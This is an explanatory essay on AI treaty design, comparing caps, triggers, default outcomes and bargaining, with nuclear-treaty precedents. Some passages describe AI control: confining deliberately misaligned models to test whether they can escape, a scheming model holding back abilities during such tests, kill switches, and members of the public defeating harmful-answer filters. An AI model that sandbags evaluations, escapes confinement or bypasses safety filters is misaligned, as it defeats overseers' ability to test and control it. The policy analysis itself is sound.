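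A safeguard that passes an honest test may still fail soon afterwards. Finke describes an experiment with filters meant to stop a model from giving harmful answers. Well-paid testers spent about 3,000 hours attacking the filters, and none got the model to give harmful answers to all ten test questions. When the developer opened a version of the system to the public, several people managed it within five days. If A and B had agreed to loosen the cap once a safeguard passed the first test, they would have loosened it because of filters that members of the public could defeat.

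A period without accidents is even weaker evidence. Under a cap, people mainly use models that were already available or that the treaty allows, so a lack of accidents provides little information about the more powerful systems that nobody may build. Suppose A and B think those systems are equally likely to be safe or dangerous. Suppose also that the permitted models have a 98% chance of going five years without accidents if the forbidden systems are safe, and a 95% chance if they are dangerous. After five years without accidents, the probability that the forbidden systems are safe would rise only from 50% to 50.8%.

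A strict version of the condition might also never be met. Finke cites a count of 370 AI incidents in 2025, of which 211 involved malicious actors. Anyone who wanted to keep the cap could cause another incident. It would make more sense to let a serious incident block a planned increase for a time, but never to treat a lack of incidents as enough to allow one.

The limits also make it harder to gather evidence that loosening them is safe. Under the MIRI draft, alignment researchers could study existing models and newly trained small ones, so even years of success would come from systems much weaker than the one they had to certify. Studying stronger systems would produce better evidence, but someone would have to build them first.

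### Plan A's rising ceiling

Plan A allows that risk in stages. Until the United States and China pause at top-expert level, the case for each increase in their shared ceiling rests on control, meaning that the AI systems could not escape or do great harm even if they tried.

Control is easier to test than alignment. *Introducing Plan A* describes data centres whose outside connections are so slow that copying a model's weights over them would take decades. Researchers would also build deliberately misaligned models in strict confinement and measure how well they can hack and manipulate people. They could then check that these skills were not enough to break out. A and B could make this a fairly exact condition, for instance that no model above the current ceiling may run until a hostile team with a model of the same strength has failed to escape. The test would still depend on the team using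 the model's full abilities, which a scheming model might hold back.

The last increase, to superintelligence, depends on solving alignment and has no such test. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, sets out how his group hopes to reach it. First, people use control to get useful work out of systems they do not fully trust. Then they study the systems' inner workings and redesign the training to produce expert-level AI that is honest and cooperative. Many of these systems then do alignment research and eventually develop a kind of AI whose safety people can understand or even prove.

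Kokotajlo expects researchers to stop and start again several times, perhaps with a different design. He doubts that a decade would be enough for humans alone, but finds it plausible that a billion aligned AI researchers, each thinking 100 times as fast as a person, could finish in a few years. Safety may also make AI less efficient. His example is a method that works well but needs ten times as much computation, which a developer in a race would probably not accept.

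He concedes that everything depends on how accurately regulators judge the risks. Even if the two governments were right 98% of the time, raising the ceiling ten times would carry about an 18% chance of at least one dangerous mistake. Warnings from the AI systems might not prevent it. In a role-playing exercise his group ran, the AI systems at several companies warned that they probably could not align their successors and recommended a pause. The players acting as CEOs told them to go faster. That game involved a race and no deal, so the pressure to go faster should be lower under Plan A, but a government that expected large economic gains from the next increase would still feel some.

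The two governments also have to choose what to loosen. Plan A lets the number of chips grow quickly and holds back research into algorithms. The researcher Tom Davidson proposes the opposite, because a world full of new data centres could have an extremely fast intelligence explosion if the deal broke down. Kokotajlo calls this a very reasonable alternative but still prefers to add chips, because governments can destroy a data centre but cannot make people forget an algorithm. Extra chips would also make it easier to use safer but less efficient methods. His preference makes sense only if the governments would actually destroy the new data centres when the deal failed.

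### A long halt or a managed climb

Supporters of a full stop think that Plan A would resume AI development too soon. Scher and colleagues say that a halt of about five years might reduce the danger substantially but might not be enough, and they prepare for a halt lasting decades. Leaders could shorten a long halt if alignment turned out to be easy. A commenter on AI Futures Project's announcement, who had worked on the scenario, preferred trying to gain more than 25 years. The commenter also mentioned the option of restricting the supply of chips while algorithms slowly improved, which might gain 15 to 30 years.

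The Plan A team fears that no deal will last that long. A comment written on the team's behalf under Mowshowitz's post gives about a 50% chance that the deal will have collapsed or badly weakened by 2040, but only about a 10% chance that a secret project would reach top-expert level undetected by then.

A simple model shows how much depends on the first number. Suppose alignment research takes 30 years during a halt, but only 10 during a climb because more capable AI helps. If a deal has a 50% chance of surviving 10 years and the risk is constant, it has a 6.7% chance of failing each year. The table compares this deal with a sturdier one.

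| | Deal fails at 6.7% a year | Deal fails at 2% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the deal outlasts a 30-year halt | 12.5% | 55% |
| Chance that it outlasts a ten-year climb | 50% | 82% |
| Added risk of catastrophe at which the climb loses its advantage | 75% | 33% |

The halt becomes the better choice if the climb adds a 75% risk of catastrophe under the fragile deal, or a 33% risk under the sturdier one. Kokotajlo's estimate of a 15% chance of total catastrophe under Plan A is below both figures. A commenter who wanted a ban on new models put the chance of extinction or loss of human control at 98% if AI companies keep advancing roughly as they do now. For someone with that view, a more durable deal hardly matters, because the climb itself is too dangerous.

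The model is crude. It counts every collapse as a complete failure, although a deal that lasted eight years would still have gained eight years. It also assumes that AI makes alignment research three times as fast, which Scher and colleagues doubt. They argue that early human-level systems may be unable to solve the problem quickly, and that systems capable enough to do so would be more dangerous. If AI did not speed up the research at all, the halt would be better at every failure rate.

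The two sides also disagree about what people would do with the extra decades. One commenter on the announcement wanted to use them to raise human intelligence, so that wiser people could decide whether to build superintelligence. A Plan A author replied that the benefits would take at least 30 years to reach most people, and that brilliant children might just race toward superintelligence faster.

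Kokotajlo also favors continued development over a complete stop because of the risk of secret projects. If the open projects keep advancing, governments can adjust their speed to stay ahead of a hidden rival, whereas even a slow rival would eventually catch up if the open projects stopped. He admits that a hidden project would probably steal much of its progress from the open ones, so advancing them too fast would help it too. He told 80,000 Hours that he might support a complete stop instead if it proved more feasible and more stable.

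Governments could sign before settling this. Plan A also begins with a halt, and Finke's five years would give them time to see how well the deal held and how far alignment research advanced without stronger models. A and B would then have better estimates of both risks when they chose between a longer halt and a climb. But A, with five times as many chips as B, would have more to gain from the climb, and B would take that into account when reading A's estimates.

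## What happens if the trigger never fires

If the trigger never fires, the agreement stays in its current phase. If A and B are still only notifying each other of training runs and cannot agree that a cap is due, they keep training and the race continues. Once they have stopped large training runs, the halt continues without a new decision until they agree on when to resume.

AI development also continues while negotiations are stalled. Scher and colleagues cite research that the computation used in frontier training runs is growing four to five times a year. At four times a year, A's largest run would grow from 10²⁶ FLOP, where notification began, to the planned cap of 10²⁷ FLOP in about 20 months. After three years it would be more than six times the cap. To comply, A would then have to stop training at a scale its companies relied on, which is harder than promising not to start.

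### Five default outcomes

| Default outcome | What it means for A and B | Who can afford to wait |
|---|---|---|
| The current phase continues without limits | They go on notifying each other while training grows | The state that wants no limits |
| Limits stay in force | The cap remains until both agree to change it | The state that wants limits |
| Limits lapse | The cap ends on a set date unless both renew it | The state that wants no limits |
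| The next phase starts anyway | The cap begins on a fallback date, even if nobody has met its condition | The state that wants the next phase |
| States turn to coercion | Each threatens or attacks the other's data centres | The state that depends less on its data centres |

One default can lead to another. If a cap lapses and B fears that A is about to build superintelligence, B may turn to sabotage a month later.

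### How the default sets the bargain

Suppose A and B adopted a five-year cap of 10²⁷ FLOP and are now negotiating what follows it. A wants no cap, B wants to keep the present one, and both could accept a cap of 10²⁸ FLOP. The table gives invented values in points.

| Outcome | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|
| Cap stays at 10²⁷ FLOP | 0 | 10 |
| Cap rises to 10²⁸ FLOP | 6 | 6 |
| No cap | 10 | 0 |

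The compromise has the highest combined score. But if the cap lapses without an agreement, A gets 10 points by waiting, so it will refuse a compromise that gives it 6. B has to add something worth at least 4 points, such as better access to its market, and can give up to 6. If B adds 5, A ends with 11 points and B with 1.

If the cap stays until both agree to change it, only B can wait. A therefore has to make the concessions, and ends with 1 point while B has 11.

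The new cap is the same in both cases, and the default determines only which government compensates the other. This assumes the two governments can find compensation that both value and trust. If they can't, the compromise fails and the default takes effect.

A cap that stays in force favours B less than the table suggests, because better algorithms weaken it. After two years of improvement at the average rate, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would achieve what took 9 × 10²⁷ FLOP at the start. A would be able to do nearly as much as under the looser cap it asked for, without conceding anything. B would have to negotiate a lower cap to keep the original effect, and A would be under less pressure to reach a deal.

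### What each proposal provides

The MIRI draft agreement reverses the default on the day the treaty takes effect. It sets no end dates or fallback for the stages before that day, which implies that each one continues if the next is never triggered. If the talks in Stage Three fail, the United States and China go on exchanging notices and testing equipment while their companies train whatever they like.

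The text is explicit about what happens after that day. The limits stay if the Executive Council disagrees, because the treaty has no end date and any change needs consensus in the Council. The technical rules also default to restriction. For example, if the available methods cannot establish what a group of chips is doing, the owner must switch them off. The main exception is emergency changes to thresholds, which lapse unless the Council approves them.

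Almost any failure to agree therefore allows training before the treaty but prevents it afterwards. This makes the decision to sign unusually consequential. A state that expects to want larger models later has its best chance to bargain before it signs, and good reason to prolong the talks.

Even a permanent halt would allow exceptions. The technical body may authorise training runs above the limit for purposes it considers safe, such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, unless the United States or China objects. The halt also might not last, even though the text has no end date. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the two countries stopped without enforcing the halt elsewhere, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years. They also foresee that leaders may one day have to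 weigh the risk of a secret project succeeding despite the treaty against the risk of abandoning the treaty and building superintelligence themselves.

Finke chooses the opposite default, under which the limits lapse if the parties cannot agree after five years on relaxation conditions or an extension. A state that dislikes the limits can therefore end them simply by continuing to object. He expects the end date to become a focus for lobbying over renewal.

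Under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, development of a model may continue unless an institute finds it too dangerous. Scholefield and colleagues describe an earlier proposal, a framework convention by Cass-Beggs and others, that reverses this rule for the most dangerous models. It would prohibit development above a line of "unacceptable risk" until adequate safety and control mechanisms exist, so the ban would remain if nobody ever invented them.

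If a campaign's deadline passes without an agreement, nothing takes effect automatically. For example, if governments have not agreed on red lines by the end of 2026, the missed deadline will not change their duties. The campaigners can set a new deadline, but a second one is usually less convincing than the first.

Plan A has a different default at each step. If there is no deal, the president carries out one of the other plans, which may be an outright race. Once a deal is made, the opening halt lasts until the two governments agree on how to resume, and the later pause at top-expert level may continue indefinitely, according to 80,000 Hours.

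The text does not cover some disputes in between. In the scenario's dispute over continual learning, Xi Jinping accepts a ban. If he had refused, the Chinese company could presumably have continued its work, and the United States could have protested, copied the work or destroyed China's new data centres.

### Destroying the data centres if Plan A collapses

That destruction is Plan A's default if the deal breaks down completely. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that a deal lasting several years would leave the world with ten or even a hundred times as much computing capacity, so a resumed race would go much faster than the one the deal had interrupted. The United States would therefore build its new data centres in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada, where the rival could destroy them without starting a world war. Each side's chips might also have kill switches that the other side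 controls.

In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson calculates how fast an intelligence explosion would be if the data centres survived. In the scenario, computing capacity grows about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033, and another hundredfold by 2040. The Plan A team estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. The first hundredfold increase would therefore make it 5² = 25 times as fast, and both together would make it 5⁴ = 625 times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033, and a day or less in 2040.

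A cheater could also gain an advantage by immediately using published algorithms that the governments had banned as too dangerous. The rival might have only days to notice and act before the cheater could copy its new models to a hidden site or send troops to guard its data centres.

Davidson worries most about whether governments would go through with destroying the data centres. If the United States cheated, China could destroy both countries' data centres or join the race. Destroying them would cause a certain and enormous loss. To prevent quick rebuilding, the two countries would also have to destroy chip factories and robot-run industry, which by then would make up most of the physical economy.

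China would also end up weaker relative to the United States. By the essay's figures, its computing capacity would fall from more than half of America's to a tenth. The United States would have 35% of the world's capacity in 2040 and China 20%, but the only capacity to survive would be a reserve equal to what each country held before the deal. The United States would own 80% of that reserve and China 8%.

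The same figures make the American threat more believable than the Chinese one, because the United States would gain relative to China by carrying it out. Chinese leaders might fear that Washington would welcome an excuse to do so. The country that was behind before the deal has the most to lose from the destruction, even though Kokotajlo's group presents it as a return to that earlier situation.

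Kill switches could make the threat easier to carry out. In the version Forethought describes, American and Chinese chips would keep running only while they received encrypted "continue" messages from the other country. If an official had to approve the message every day, a government that hesitated would shut down the other's chips by doing nothing. But a system fault or a trade dispute could also shut them down. Davidson mentions the more drastic remedy of letting highly reliable AI systems destroy the data centres without human approval once they detect a violation.

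His own proposal, to hold back data centres instead of algorithms, would avoid the problem. Governments could still add chips later if that turned out to be safer, but they would struggle to give up data centres that already supported their economies. He is not sure his proposal is better overall, and is sympathetic to Plan A. The choice depends largely on how dangerous the world would be without a deal. A faster intelligence explosion can hardly make things worse if one is already 99% likely to kill everyone, but the surplus of chips could raise the risk a great deal if it would otherwise be 10%.

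### Relying on threatened sabotage

Another approach, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), relies on coercion from the start. Under this deterrence strategy, proposed in 2025, a state that made an aggressive bid for dominance in AI could expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They might quietly corrupt a training run or, at the extreme, strike the data centre. Supporters think AI projects are so easy to sabotage that the leading powers are already in this position.

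MAIM needs no treaty and no shared finding, so it can operate when every trigger has failed. It can also change the bargain between A and B. Suppose B sabotages A's projects half of the time after the cap lapses, and sabotage leaves A with −5 points instead of 10. A can then expect only 2.5 points from waiting, so it would do better to accept the compromise, which is worth 6.

But B has to be willing to carry out the threat and risk retaliation. It must also judge which training runs amount to a bid for dominance, with less evidence than inspectors would have and perhaps only days to decide. A might regard the same run as routine. A and B would then be having the same disputes about tests and incidents that made the trigger hard to agree on, but with B deciding whether to attack.

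### Three nuclear treaties that stalled or ran out

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is a clear case of a trigger that never fired. It opened for signature on 24 September 1996 and enters into force 180 days after ratification by 44 named states, all of which took part in the 1996 disarmament conference and had nuclear power or research reactors. Nine of those ratifications are still missing. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

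The rule gave each of the 44 states a veto. Even if each had been 98% likely to ratify, independently of the others, the chance of all 44 ratifying was 0.98⁴⁴, or about 41%. Requiring any 40 of the 44 would have raised the chance above 99%, but the ban could then have taken effect without the United States or Russia, which would have left it meaning little. An AI treaty could name far fewer states, because only a few own most of the chips.

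Although the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is still not in force, its signatories set up a commission in November 1996 that has since built most of a worldwide monitoring network. The network's stations detected all six North Korean tests. In the 29 years after the treaty opened for signature, the five recognised nuclear powers announced no tests, though India and Pakistan tested in 1998. The right to on-site inspections begins only when the treaty enters into force.

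This is encouraging, but the countries that had tested most gave up fairly little by refraining from tests, because they kept their weapons and could study them with computer simulations. An AI developer that informally observed a cap would see a competitor pass it within months, and there would be no equivalent of a seismometer to detect who had broken the understanding.

START II shows that a treaty can fail to take effect when states tie it to another agreement. Presidents George H. W. Bush and Boris Yeltsin signed it in January 1993. It would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads and cut each side's limit on strategic warheads from 6,000 under the first START treaty to between 3,000 and 3,500. The US Senate approved it in 1996. Russia's parliament approved it in 2000, on conditions that included American approval of related agreements on missile defence. The Senate never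 approved those agreements, and the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty on 13 June 2002. The next day, Russia declared that START II no longer bound it.

START II's failure did limited damage because the first START treaty did not depend on it and stayed in force, with its limits and inspections, until 2009. The American and Russian presidents had also signed a simpler treaty in May 2002 that committed each country to cut its deployed warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 by the end of 2012. Warhead numbers kept falling, although Russia kept its multi-warhead missiles.

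New START had no successor treaty ready to replace it. It capped the United States and Russia at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and allowed a single extension of up to five years, which they used in 2021. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. When Russia suspended its participation in 2023, it said it would keep to the numerical limits. In September 2025, Vladimir Putin offered to observe them for another year after the treaty ended if the United States did the same. Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but his government did not formally accept.

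New START, the treaty limiting US and Russian nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. Trump called for a better agreement to replace it, and within a week Russia's foreign minister said his country would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did. A limit can therefore outlast its treaty for a time if one side promises to keep to it as long as the other does. Warheads take years to build and deploy, so each side would have some warning if the other broke such a promise. An AI cap would allow much less warning, because a company with a large enough cluster could break it in two weeks.

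### When silence is good news

Many people would not see it as a failure if a tightening trigger never fired. Suppose the institutes of the Conditional AI Safety Treaty test every large model for ten years and never find one too dangerous. Companies have kept building, patients have received new drugs, and no government has had to impose a cap. For someone who expected AI to be manageable, the system has worked as intended. A fallback date would then impose the cap even though the tests had found no model that justified it.

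Limits on AI have real drawbacks, many of which their advocates admit. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would give up beneficial AI and create some openings for authoritarian abuse. They also call bans a generally poor way to deal with dangerous technology. *Introducing Plan A* favours a managed slowdown, but it describes blocking technological progress as historically one of the worst possible bets, with avoidable poverty and deaths among the results. It adds that delay leaves people exposed for longer to dangers that AI might help reduce, such as engineered pandemics.

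Séb Krier, a critic of Plan A, thinks it fixes too much in advance and leaves too little room for trial and error. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* says the exact opposite is true. Another critic raises privacy in an exchange with AI Futures Project, pointing out that the plan would set a cap of 100,000 H100-equivalents of computing capacity for conversations that companies never store, compared with 100 billion for services without that protection. If the condition for ending the controls is never met, monitoring under the plan could become permanent. AI Futures Project replies that surveillance would be worse under every alternative except a full shutdown, and that Plan A would still work with much more private use.

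Instead of limits, sceptics also propose building defences and adapting, as people have done with most dangerous technologies. Scher and colleagues reply that some attacks, perhaps including biological ones, may always be cheaper than the defence. Even where defenders eventually win, as they may in cybersecurity, attackers could be ahead for a time. Much of the disagreement is about how long that would last and how much harm attackers could do in the meantime.

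A trigger that never fires is reassuring only if the tests behind it can detect dangerous models. In the invented set of 100 models, ten of which were dangerous, a clause that required proof of danger let 95 models through, including six dangerous ones. Passing the test therefore lowered the chance that a model was dangerous from 10% to only 6.3%. A and B could learn more from the absence of a trigger if they regularly gave the testers a model with a known dangerous ability, to check whether the testers found it. A sceptical government should welcome these drills, because they would make a clean record much harder to dismiss.

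### Writing a better default

A fallback date prevents endless delay, and it need not bring in the full cap. A and B could add this to the inspection clause:

> If the Joint Inspectorate has not certified its tools within three years of this Treaty's entry into force, a cap of 10²⁸ FLOP shall apply at declared sites. The cap shall fall to 10²⁷ FLOP ninety days after certification.

If the largest runs start at 10²⁶ FLOP and grow fourfold a year, they will reach 6.4 × 10²⁷ after three years. Nobody would have to cancel a run on the day the looser cap took effect, but the cap would start to limit the largest runs a few months later. B would no longer face unlimited growth. A would still prefer that the tools stay uncertified, but by obstructing it would get a cap ten times looser instead of no cap.

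The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows states to apply a treaty provisionally, before it enters into force, if they agree to. Governments applied the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade provisionally from January 1948 until the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995. A and B could observe their cap from the day they signed, while their legislatures debated it. Either could end provisional application by announcing that it would not join the treaty, so the arrangement would last only while both still meant to ratify.

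Moving in partial steps reduces the damage when one condition for the next phase is not met. If inspectors can count chips reliably but cannot yet tell what the chips are doing, they could certify the counting method so that a limit on chips can begin. Limits can also be loosened in steps. A treaty could allow larger training runs for medical models long before anyone agreed that general systems were safe. START's survival also suggests that an earlier limit should stay in force until its replacement takes effect.

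An automatic review makes the parties explain why a trigger has not fired. The test ban treaty has a weak version of this: since 1999, the states that have ratified it have met about every two years to discuss how to bring it into force, but they can only encourage the others to ratify. A stronger review could begin after two years without a finding and require each government to publish its reasons. An outside panel could then recommend an interim measure, such as more inspectors or a higher cap, which would apply for a year unless both governments rejected it. Since the panel could recommend either looser or tighter terms, neither government could rely on the lack of a finding to keep the terms it prefers.

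The strongest defaults are those that both sides dislike. If all large training stopped whenever A and B failed to renew their cap, and each valued that outcome at 2 points, both would prefer the compromise worth 6 and neither could gain by waiting. The MIRI draft's rule for chips that inspectors cannot verify has some of this effect, because an owner who wants the chips turned back on has to help make verification work. But if the talks failed anyway, a government would have to shut down a valuable industry because its diplomats had missed a date, and it might refuse.
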